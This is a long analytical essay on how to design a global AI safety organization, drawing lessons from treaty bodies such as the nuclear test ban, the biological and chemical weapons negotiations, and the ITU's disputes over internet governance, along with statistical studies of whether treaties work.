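# Designing a global AI safety organization: lessons from multilateral technology bodies that failed or stalled

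## The bodies that failed, stalled or worked, and what is proposed for AI

On November 23, 2026, United Nations (UN) Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to agree "within the next year" on a framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), backed by independent oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The United States, where AI development has gone fastest, rejects the idea. In September, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country wanted no part of any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). China, the other leading developer, does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

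Governments have tried since 1946 to put powerful technologies under international bodies. Some of those bodies work, but others were never created, have no legal force, or have too little money to do much. In several cases, an early choice by the negotiators was a major reason for the failure.

A *multilateral body* is an organization, forum or treaty process that many states run together. A *global AI safety organization* is any such body, proposed or existing, whose purpose is to reduce serious risks from advanced AI. The term covers bodies with different powers, from an advisory panel to a corps of inspectors. Most current proposals concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

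### How states create an international body

International bodies are usually created by treaty, in seven stages: a negotiating mandate, a text, signature, ratification, entry into force, a secretariat and a budget. A proposal can stop at any of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has had trouble at most of them.

A group of states must first agree to negotiate. The terms they set are the negotiators' *mandate*, a word also used for the tasks and powers that states later give to the finished body. If states refuse to negotiate, the effort ends. A narrow mandate does less obvious harm, because negotiators have no authority to discuss whatever it leaves out. States have not yet agreed to negotiate Guterres's framework. In a UN News Service report republished by allAfrica (2026), he asks them to "begin discussions", which is much less than finishing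 a framework in twelve months.

The negotiators then have to adopt a text. Under the general rule described in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a conference adopts a treaty by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Disarmament forums often work by *consensus* instead, which means a text passes only if no state formally objects. The test ban talks took place under a consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, and ended on August 9, 1996 without unanimity. The treaty survived because its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on September 10. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history from an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, calls this ending unusual.

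When a treaty also needs ratification, signing it does not bind the state to its terms, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty process, and it obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

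A state gives its binding consent by *ratification*. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, but it also gives domestic opponents time to act. President Bill Clinton signed the test ban in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 to 48 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021). The United States has still not ratified it.

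Even then, the treaty may bind nobody until its *entry into force*, when it becomes law for the states that have ratified it. Each of them is then called a *state party*. Most multilateral treaties require a set number of ratifications to enter into force, and some also require particular states to be among them. The test ban's drafters listed 44 states with nuclear technology and required all of them to ratify. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the organization preparing for the treaty's entry into force (CTBTO, 2026). The treaty was still not in force because it lacked ratification by nine of the 44, including the United States, Russia and China.

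A body also needs a *secretariat*, its permanent staff. States often wait until a treaty enters into force before they hire one, but the test ban's signatories set up a Provisional Technical Secretariat to do the work in the meantime, according to the Arms Control Association. The organization in Vienna has nearly 300 staff. More than 90 percent of the 337 monitoring facilities that the treaty calls for are running, and they have detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared. The staff cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

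The budget comes last and is never permanently settled, because member states have to keep paying. The test ban organization costs about $130 million a year. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that in August 2026 funding problems were threatening the organization's monitoring.

There are shorter routes. A declaration often creates no legal obligations, and a memorandum of understanding typically needs no ratification. States can also agree first on a framework treaty with general aims and later on protocols with specific duties. The *Treaty Reference Guide* says this method makes the process simpler and faster, and gives the ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987 as its example. Guterres's phrase, a "principles-based multilateral framework", could describe nearly any of these forms, but the choice affects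 whether governments can meet his deadline. They could plausibly agree on a declaration within a year. A treaty with inspectors would probably take longer. The test ban took several years to negotiate, and thirty years after its adoption, nine more governments must still ratify it before it can enter into force.

### Five outcomes

Seven historical cases bear most closely on the design of an AI body, and they ended in five different ways.

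Two of the bodies were never created. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control the world's dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union would not accept the terms. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have set up an organization to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force without inspectors since 1975. The organization for the nuclear test ban exists and functions, but its treaty is not in force.

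The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards for telecommunications, is in no danger of disappearing, but it suffered a setback in 2012, when many governments refused to sign revised rules that they feared would extend its role to the internet. Starting in 1979, the UN set up a series of funds for science and technology in developing countries, which received far less money than their planners had hoped for. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol have succeeded. The convention's organization inspects chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles, and the protocol has nearly ended the production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

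| Case | Dates | Aim | Outcome | Design decision it illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International atomic authority | Proposed 1946; deadlock by 1948 | Own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere | Never created | Members: which powers must join, and on what terms |
| Biological weapons protocol | Talks 1995–2001 | Add declarations and inspections to an existing ban | Never created | Inspection: how much access, and what it can prove |
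| Nuclear test ban | Talks 1994–96; adopted 1996 | End all nuclear explosions | Created, not legally in force | Members and decision rule: whose consent is necessary |
| International Telecommunication Union | Founded 1865; disputed conference 2012 | Revise telecommunications rules, with the internet in dispute | Refused a wider mandate | Mandate: how far a body's tasks should reach |
| UN technology funds | From 1979 | Pay for science and technology in developing countries | Created, short of money | Inducements: who pays for the promised benefits |
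| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993; in force 1997 | Ban and destroy chemical weapons | Working | Inspection: access that protects trade secrets |
| Montreal Protocol | Agreed 1987; in force 1989 | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Working | Inducements and upkeep: trade rules, aid and regular revision |

These labels are rough. A body counts as "working" if it has legal force and carries out its tasks, even if some members cheat, as Syria did when it used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The test ban organization detects the explosions it was set up to detect, so it is not a plain failure. The biological weapons ban is in force and lacks only a way to check compliance.

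### What an international body can do

People who call for an international AI agency often want it to do quite different jobs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists eight possible functions, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as computing chips. Five broader functions are enough for comparing the historical bodies: assessing science, setting standards, inspecting, enforcing and sharing benefits. These functions differ greatly in what they require governments to give up.

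Scientific assessment demands the least of governments. Experts weigh the evidence and publish what they can agree on, and governments remain free to ignore it. The standard model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues doubted that this model could easily be applied to AI, because in 2023 there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. The UN nevertheless set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

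A standards body defines safe practice and usually helps national regulators apply it. Its standards can also spread beyond its members. For example, many states outside the Financial Action Task Force follow its rules against money laundering because they think it is in their interest. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, called for common standards to measure the capabilities and risks of frontier models at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026. The problem is that international standard-setting is slow, while a model at the frontier one year can be outdated and widely available the next.

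Inspection is one part of *verification*, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether states keep their commitments. Verification varies in strictness. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) goes further by monitoring whether countries have adopted proper safety rules, and the IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Treaties that allow on-site inspection generally begin with a *declaration*, a state's formal report of its relevant sites or activities, which inspectors can then check. Some also allow a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit that one state requests because it suspects another of a breach. The biological weapons protocol called this an "investigation". The usual way to protect site owners' secrets is *managed access*, a set of rules that lets inspectors check a site while its owner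 shields unrelated information.

It tends to be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring. Even so, some of the proposals that Ho and colleagues discuss would have inspectors visit large data centers. At the same Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed international systems for evaluation and verification.

Few international bodies can penalize breaches on their own, so governments mostly do it for them. States close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could likewise restrict imports of AI from countries that a future organization has not certified. According to allAfrica, French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message to the Barbados summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security,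 which 18 heads of state and government had signed.

*Benefit-sharing* is the offer of money, technology or access to states in return for joining or complying. It gives governments without frontier developers of their own a reason to take part. The offer is difficult to make with AI because the most capable models are *dual-use*, meaning they can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, so an organization that shared them would also spread some of the danger. Computing power may be easier to share. Participants at the summit proposed regional pools of AI processors that poorer countries could use, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

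Guterres asked for most of this in a single framework. His list includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help putting these into practice, but it does not include penalties.

Drafters of the founding text have to choose among these functions before most other decisions, because the choice determines which countries have to take part. A science panel can publish a useful report without the approval of every major power, but inspectors of frontier AI who could enter neither the United States nor China would have very little to inspect. The mandate therefore comes first, followed by membership, the rule for making decisions, the rights of inspectors, the inducements to join, and finally the staff, the money and the means of keeping the rules up to date.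 The cases below follow the same order.

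## What past failures can and cannot prove

The talks on a biological weapons protocol ran under a consensus rule and collapsed in 2001. The collapse alone does not prove that the rule did harm, or that consensus would be a mistake in an AI treaty, because the chemical weapons talks also ran under consensus and in 1992 produced a convention that now has 193 member states. The rule may still have done harm in the biological weapons talks.

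### How design lessons go wrong

The simplest mistake is to study only failures. If every failed negotiation on a list took years, the successful ones may have taken just as long, but the list alone can't show that. Political scientists have made the reverse mistake of focusing on survivors. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, points to the large literature on why NATO outlived the Cold War, which rarely mentions the alliances that dissolved once the threat faded. Many of those alliances may also have had the features that scholars credit for NATO's survival.

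Another mistake is to pick one cause when several were present. Writers on AI often cite the American plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority, but they draw different lessons from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history in this way. One blames the plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and warns against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. That may be good advice, but if Cold War tension would have defeated any plan, a fairer one would have failed too. We can't test this because the negotiation happened only once.

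It is even harder to tell a bad design from a lack of political will. A weak inspection clause may be a drafting error, or it may be the most that governments would accept. In that case, a stronger clause would only have led some of them not to sign the treaty.

Some scholars suspect that governments build weak organizations on purpose. The argument comes from research on US government agencies, which found that when factions disagree about what an agency should do, their compromises leave it unable to do much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) considers whether governments might likewise put an unwanted international body in an unattractive city and give its staff no power. Gray doubts that this happens often, because no government has to create an international organization. The Caribbean Community, a trade organization, put its secretariat in Georgetown to honor Guyana's prime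 minister for helping to found it. Guyana was relatively prosperous then, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, with a violent capital, and the secretariat had trouble filling its senior posts.

One practical check is what the objecting government was willing to accept. If it proposed different wording, the design probably mattered. If it turned down every version, better drafting would not have helped. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, recommends a similar diagnosis before reforming an existing organization, to establish whether members no longer want the work done or the staff lack the capacity to do it. More money will do little in the first case.

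### What the large samples show

Statistical studies of many treaties avoid some of these problems. The broadest one appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, and Poirier and Hoffman, who worked on it, summarize it for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved. About 82 of those studies gave enough detail for the team to pool their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. The researchers converted the results to a common statistical scale so that they could compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labor.

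Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In the other five areas (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. The worst results came from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with increases in child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face little penalty for a breach. If so, states sometimes join agreements they don't intend to honor, which is evidence against Gray's more trusting view.

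The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Among other treaties, only enforcement was associated with better results. This raises doubts about proposals such as Guterres's, which rely on oversight and transparency without penalties.

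*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the published study plan, already included comparisons by policy area, enforcement mechanism and number of countries, so the researchers did not go looking for a striking pattern after the fact. But governments choose which treaties have penalties. They probably accept penalties more readily where they already mean to comply, and that willingness would then explain both the penalties and the good results. The sample is also tiny compared with the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and it contains only treaties whose effects someone had measured.

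The result on oversight is easy to overinterpret. A body cannot punish a breach that nobody has detected, so enforcement usually needs some oversight to work. An average effect of zero across environmental treaties is also consistent with individual successes like the Montreal Protocol.

Smaller negotiating forums seemed to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it, but Poirier and Hoffman call this relationship only "suggestive". They also found measurable effects for treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and none for those from UN agencies. But the World Trade Organization is not small, and it negotiates about trade, where treaties work anyway. Its record is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI treaty would do better outside the UN.

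Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. That figure overstates the failures, since 101 of the 218 had merged with another body or handed their work to a successor. The rest include 58 that were dissolved and 48 that gradually stopped operating. About half of the 218 ended within twenty years of their founding.

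Deaths of international organizations clustered around wars and other upheavals, which the people who draft a charter can't control. Technical and scientific organizations were less likely to die than economic ones. Of the 19 technical bodies that existed in 1914, 17 survived the First World War and its aftermath, including the International Telecommunication Union. Security organizations died more often, although that result is statistically significant only if replaced organizations count as alive. A global AI safety organization could be a technical body or a security one, depending on whether it sets testing standards or polices a military rivalry.

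However, an organization can survive without achieving much. Gray studied 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013 and classed each one, year by year, as alive, a "zombie" or dead. An organization was alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded as much with one another as their size, distance and other basic characteristics would predict. It was a zombie if it was still active but trade fell short of that level, and dead if the standard yearbook of international organizations listed it as inactive or did not list it at all. Across all the years, about 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

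Stagnation is a crude measure of failure. The Economic Community of West African States never did much for trade, but it later built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in the mid-1990s but revived after the Arab Spring. Gray's 2026 brief therefore warns against treating stagnation as failure, because an organization that keeps meeting also keeps its legal authority and institutional memory.

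Gray attributes the differences to staffing. Organizations were more likely to be alive if their officials had real freedom to act and if the secretariat was in a city where people wanted to live, which Gray measured by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees there. Gray measured the freedom officials had in practice because members can later allow less than the founding treaty grants. This makes the measure more realistic, but it also means that the measure partly reflects political will, since officials keep that freedom only while governments tolerate it.

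Smaller forums seem to produce more effective treaties, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organizations with more members last longer. Both can be true, because a large organization may last for decades without achieving much. Successful organizations may also attract members, which would make size a result of success rather than a cause.

None of these studies can explain why a body was never created. The atomic authority proposed in 1946 cannot appear in a count of organizations, and a treaty that nobody adopted has no effects to measure. A designer has to compare individual cases to understand those failures.

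### Comparing the biological and chemical weapons talks

The usual way to find out why a negotiation failed is to compare two cases that are alike in most respects but ended differently, and look for what else was different. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described this "method of difference" in 1843. The biological weapons protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention make a good pair because both negotiations tried to combine a ban with inspections of an industry that mostly does harmless work.

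| Suspected cause of failure | Biological protocol (rejected 2001) | Chemical convention (agreed 1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus rule | Present | Present |
| Dual-use technology | Present | Present |
| Companies' trade secrets | Present | Present |
| Dispute between richer and poorer states over export controls | Present | Present |
| Opposition of a leading power | Present: the United States rejected the draft | Absent: the United States backed the treaty |

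None of the first four factors can explain the failure by itself, since the chemical talks succeeded despite them. They may still have contributed. A consensus rule, for example, does little damage while every major power wants the treaty, but it does a great deal of damage once one of them does not.

That leaves American opposition, which explains little unless we know why the United States objected. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) cites concern about proprietary information. Trade secrets are therefore a possible explanation again, although the table seemed to rule them out. The table records only whether a problem was present, not how severe it was, and secrets may have been harder to protect in biology than in chemistry.

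The two negotiations also differed in ways that are not on the list. The chemical talks finished just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow were cooperating unusually well, while the biological talks ended under a new US administration. Biological weapons were already illegal, so a government could reject the protocol and still keep the ban. If the chemical talks had failed, there would have been no global ban on possessing chemical weapons. Comparing two cases can rule out some simple explanations, but it cannot show which of the remaining ones is right.

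In a third case, the nuclear test ban, the monitoring organization is running even though the treaty had neither consensus nor American ratification. Opposition from a leading power therefore does not always stop a body from being built. Similarly, Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that the shock of a region's dominant state leaving an organization can lead to reform or make the organization more resilient. But their finding concerns existing organizations, which have staff and a budget to fall back on that a draft treaty lacks.

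The best remaining explanation for 2001 is that a leading power objected, partly to protect its companies' secrets, in a forum where one objection was enough to block agreement. This explanation is more useful to a designer than the advice to "avoid consensus". The drafters of an AI treaty could offer better protection for secrets, or plan in advance where to take the text if one government blocks it.

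### Whether any of this applies to AI

Many critics think AI is too different from older technologies for such comparisons to be worth much. Most of the objections Hatz collects concern nuclear weapons. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can measure uranium, but AI is largely software, and once someone releases a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), others can copy them. AI also develops faster than international institutions can respond. Governments disagree about the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown them what an atomic bomb could do.

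These objections are not equally strong. Private ownership separates AI from the early atomic programs, but not from the chemical industry, where inspectors routinely visit company plants. The point about software is more serious. One common answer is to monitor the specialized chips that advanced AI needs, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium. The world had a shared view of the atomic danger in 1946, and the atomic authority failed anyway, so such agreement is clearly not enough to produce a strong treaty, though it may be necessary.

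Hatz replies that most uses of the nuclear analogy do not depend on a close likeness. History can supply concepts, warn against approaches that failed, and make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. This argument is convincing when a past case only suggests a mechanism. Managed access, for example, came from arms control, and an engineer can ask whether it would work in a data center without assuming that AI talks will go the way the chemical weapons talks did. The argument is less convincing for warnings, because anyone who says that an AI plan will fail because a similar plan failed in 1946 is making a prediction that depends on how alike the two situations are.

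The historical cases do least to answer the objection that AI changes faster than the technologies they dealt with. The test ban treaty's 1996 text still fits after its long wait to enter into force, because a nuclear explosion is much the same thing in 2026 as it was then, but a definition of frontier AI might be outdated within three years.

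## Setting the mandate: the telecommunication union and the internet

In 1988 the members of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, agreed on a treaty designed for telephone calls, and within ten years the internet had begun to replace the networks the treaty described. Between 1997 and 2012 the ITU's secretariat and many of its members tried several times to bring the internet under the organization, and other members refused nearly every time. They were responding to the role the ITU sought rather than to any weakness, since it had money, expert staff and almost every state in the world as a member.

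### Rules for telephone calls

The International Telecommunication Regulations, which ITU members signed in Melbourne in December 1988, set general terms for traffic between national networks, most of which were run by state monopolies. The treaty also covered payment. When a caller in France rang Senegal, the French operator collected the charge and paid the Senegalese operator an agreed amount per minute. People in rich countries made more calls to poor countries than they received from them, so poor countries earned a good deal of foreign currency.

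The internet grew up outside this system. One article of the regulations let operators make "special arrangements", and companies used this to lease international lines and send data over them on commercial terms. Engineers developed the internet's technical standards outside the ITU, in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has no government members and lets anyone take part. Regional registries handed out the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another.

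Most of the later conflict was over domain names. Every web address that ends in .fr or .com depends on a short master file, the root zone, which records who runs each top-level domain. If two organizations kept rival versions of the file, the same name could lead to different places, so somebody has to control it. US government contractors had controlled it since the 1980s, when the internet was still mainly a research network that the government paid for.

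The ITU first sought a role in running internet domain names in 1997, when a committee of engineers, trademark specialists and ITU staff proposed seven new top-level domains and a body in Geneva to run them. The ITU's secretary-general offered to keep the official copy of the agreement and hosted the signing ceremony. The US State Department complained that the secretariat had acted without authority from its member states. In 1998 the US Commerce Department turned instead to a new nonprofit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN processed requests to change the root zone, but no change took effect until the department approved it.

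### The summits in Geneva and Tunis

ITU members also proposed the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Its official subject was countries' unequal access to communications, but the negotiations soon focused on control of the internet. China, Brazil, South Africa and others wanted governments to oversee it together, while the United States and most other rich countries wanted to keep ICANN. The Geneva summit could not settle this, so it asked UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan to convene a Working Group on Internet Governance, with forty members from governments, companies and civil society.

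The UN's Working Group on Internet Governance reported in mid-2005. It defined internet governance as the shared rules and programs "that shape the evolution and use of the Internet". The word "use" made the definition broad enough to cover spam, crime, privacy and speech as well as names and addresses. The group could not agree on who should be in charge, so it offered four models of oversight.

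| Model | Who would oversee the internet's names and addresses | What would happen to ICANN |
|---|---|---|
| Global Internet Council | Governments, under the UN, in place of the US Commerce Department | It would answer to the council |
| No new overseer | Nobody new, though ICANN's committee of government advisers might gain influence | It would carry on |
| International Internet Council | Governments, with none of them pre-eminent | The council would handle policy questions about its work |
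| Three linked bodies | A policy council that governments lead, beside a separate discussion forum | A global successor would replace it, led by companies and overseen by governments |

None of these models gave the job to the ITU by name, but the ITU was seeking a role for itself. In 2004 Houlin Zhao, the head of its standards bureau, proposed giving governments blocks of next-generation internet addresses to distribute in competition with the regional registries. The registries already distributed addresses, and the new system had so many that a shortage was not a concern.

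In June 2005 the United States announced that it would keep its power to approve changes to the root zone. Three months later the European Union, which the United States had counted as an ally, proposed a new arrangement that would let governments jointly set basic policy on names and addresses. On the eve of the Tunis summit, negotiators reached a compromise that left the existing bodies in place. Governments declared that "existing arrangements for Internet governance have worked effectively". They also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to companies and civil society as well as states. Its mandate gave it no oversight function and said it would not replace any existing body.

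The same text called for "enhanced cooperation" among governments, on an equal footing, on internet policy but not on daily technical operations. It did not specify where this cooperation would happen or what it would involve. Two UN working groups later tried to work out what the phrase required, but finished in 2014 and 2018 without agreed recommendations. The vague wording made a deal possible in Tunis, but it also let both sides claim afterward that the deal supported their position.

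### Dubai, 2012

In 2006 ITU members decided to revise the 1988 regulations. They had good reason to, because most state monopolies had lost their exclusive rights and much of the payment system was obsolete. The World Conference on International Telecommunications opened in Dubai on December 3, 2012. Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's secretary-general, had assured governments that the conference would not deal with control of the internet and would decide by consensus, but both assurances turned out to be wrong.

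Before the conference, a lobby group for European telephone companies had proposed that whoever sends internet traffic should pay the network that delivers it, much as telephone operators did. Large American websites would have paid most of these charges. On December 5 the US House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 for a resolution against government control of the internet. Then a Russian draft leaked, supported by China, the United Arab Emirates and several other Arab states. It would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. The sponsors withdrew the draft within days, but it made their more modest proposals look like first steps toward the same goal.

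The text that the conference adopted was much milder. A disputed article on security, numbered 5A in the drafts, requires states to "endeavour to ensure" that international networks are secure and robust. Article 5B says states should try to stop the spread of "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", or spam. Opponents pointed out that network operators cannot tell spam from other mail without examining the messages or their senders, so a government could cite the article as international approval for filtering political speech. They also worried about the word "security", because Russian and Chinese diplomats used it to cover harmful information as well as attacks on equipment. Negotiators tried to meet these fears with a sentence near the start of the treaty that excluded "the content-related aspects of telecommunications", but the United States and its allies did not think it was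 enough.

They also objected to a resolution on the internet that accompanied the treaty. The resolution was not binding, and part of it repeated language from Tunis about the equal role of all governments. But it invited states to state their positions on internet policy at ITU meetings, and it instructed the secretary-general to help the ITU play an active part in the internet's development. Supporters thought governments had already accepted almost all of it in 2005, while opponents thought it made the ITU the place where the Tunis argument would continue.

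The way the conference adopted the resolution made things worse. At about 1:30 a.m. on December 13, the chairman, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked delegations to raise their nameplates to get a sense of their views. He saw more support than opposition and declared the resolution adopted. Spain's delegate asked whether that had been a vote, and Al Ghanim said it had not.

A real vote followed that evening on a different matter. African states wanted the preamble to recognize every state's right of access to international telecommunication services, which countries under US sanctions, such as Sudan, complained of being denied. Iran called for a vote, and the proposal passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The American delegation then announced it would not sign the treaty, and several allies made similar statements.

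On December 14, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so. They included Russia, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, as well as Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, India, Kenya, Chile, the Philippines and every member of the European Union did not sign. Both groups included democracies, and both included rich and poor countries. The conference was meant to modernize the 1988 rules, but the new regulations took effect in 2015 only for the states that accepted them, and the rest stayed under the old ones.

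### Coordination or control of content

Two neighboring countries that broadcast on the same frequency will interfere with each other, and each government controls only its own transmitters, so they need somebody to coordinate them. The ITU does this for radio, and few governments question its right to do so. The internet also needed coordination, but by 1998 ICANN, the registries and the IETF were providing it. The networks worked, and the people who ran them had no reason to switch to the ITU. Governments that disliked the ITU's proposals could defeat them by keeping the existing arrangements.

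The incumbents also made a good case for themselves. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) defends the IETF on the grounds that anyone can join its work without a fee, anyone can use its standards, and nobody has to adopt them. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, supports the IETF and campaigns against a wider role for the ITU, so it is not neutral, but these three claims are easy to check and true.

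Governments also disagreed about how the ITU would use its new role. Some officials wanted only to coordinate names, addresses and payments. Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister, told Touré in 2011 that he was interested in international control of the internet through the ITU. The phrase "internet governance" covered both aims, so governments tended to judge a proposal by its sponsors as much as by its wording. Article 5B, for example, could be read as a clause about spam or as a license for censorship, depending on whether a government trusted the sponsors.

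Better design would probably have helped in Dubai. The American delegation came with proposals for modest changes to the 1988 treaty and said it could not accept a treaty that dealt with the internet. The final text also included far less contested provisions, such as clearer prices for mobile phone users abroad and better connections for landlocked countries. Nearly every country might have signed a treaty limited to those subjects, although some of the 89 that signed the final text would have considered it barely worth negotiating.

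### The case for the ITU

The ITU's supporters had a stronger case than the talk of censorship suggests. The United States held a power over a global network that no other government shared or had agreed to. In August 2005, after complaints from American conservative groups, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay its decision on a proposed .xxx domain for pornography. ICANN delayed the decision, rejected the proposal in 2006, and eventually approved the domain in 2011. A government that feared American pressure on its national domain could point to this episode. Washington could reply that it had never removed a country's domain for political reasons, but other governments would still have to rely on American restraint.

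Each member state has one vote at the ITU, so Brazil and Senegal have as much voting power there as the United States, whereas in ICANN governments mainly give advice. Open meetings are also less open in practice, because taking part means paying for flights and spending weeks on technical documents in English. Large American companies could do this far more easily than a ministry in a small African state. The counterargument is that a government's vote does not necessarily represent its people, especially on questions such as censorship.

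Poorer countries also had a financial grievance. Their internet providers often paid for the whole line to the United States or Europe, even though traffic flowed in both directions. Income from telephone calls was shrinking at the same time. African providers complained in 2002 that paying for the whole line cost their continent several hundred million dollars a year. The ITU's members had already recommended, over American objections, that the two sides negotiate a fairer division of the cost.

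The complaint was fair, but the telephone model may not have been the best remedy. Part of the cost arose because messages between users in the same African city often travelled through Europe or America. A local exchange point, where a country's providers connect directly, avoids that detour. Kenya's first exchange closed soon after it opened in 2000 because the state telephone monopoly objected, and it reopened in 2002. The old monopolies, which gained most from the ITU's payment rules, sometimes obstructed cheaper access. The Internet Society still opposes compulsory "sender-pays" rules, saying they would raise costs for small operators and hurt users in developing countries.

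### What governments built instead

The Internet Governance Forum has met every year since 2006. Critics call it a talking shop, and in a sense its founders intended that, since they gave it no power to make decisions. States that would have fought an oversight council could attend without risk. The UN General Assembly renewed the forum's mandate in 2010 and 2015, and made it permanent in December 2025 as part of its twenty-year review of the world summits. The Internet Society reports that the review also reaffirmed the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civil society share the work with governments. In a joint report, the Internet Society and ICANN credit the forum with progress in the internet's reach and resilience. But both organizations benefit from a forum that cannot overrule them, and it is hard to show what would have happened without it.

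The special position of the United States ended by a different route. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American surveillance, and the heads of ICANN, the IETF and the regional registries then called for a faster end to ICANN's dependence on one government. In March 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to give up its role on certain conditions. One was that neither another government nor an intergovernmental organization could replace it, which ruled out the ITU. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the government's contract with ICANN expired on October 1, 2016.

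The ITU's supporters had correctly identified a defect, which governments and engineers eventually fixed without the ITU. ICANN's new bylaws forbid it to act outside its mission, including by regulating the content that internet services carry. Anyone harmed by a breach can bring a claim before an independent panel, whose decisions bind ICANN. The Dubai treaty had also excluded content, but it left each government to interpret the exclusion for itself, and the treaty's opponents distrusted those governments.

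### The ITU's mandate on AI

The ITU's members have so far set narrower limits for AI. *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski on the internet policy site CircleID, traces the organization's first general resolution on AI to proposals from the United States and Canada and from European governments. In *Resolution 214* (2022), member states told the ITU to work on AI only "within its mandate and core competencies", which in practice meant using AI to make telecommunications more efficient and building the networks that AI services need. The resolution also lists other organizations with projects or standards on AI, including UNESCO, the OECD and a joint committee of the two main international standards organizations.

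The wording left some room for growth. The ITU secretary-general's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups the organization's AI activities under three headings, one of them "Standards and Policy", and notes a request for more money. The ITU's work on the internet had expanded in much the same way, beginning, according to the Internet Society, with a conference in 1998. That expansion came largely through resolutions, which need no ratification. The United States has accepted this method. Its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asks members to leave the ITU's founding treaties alone and change direction through resolutions, which it calls "more dynamic mechanisms".

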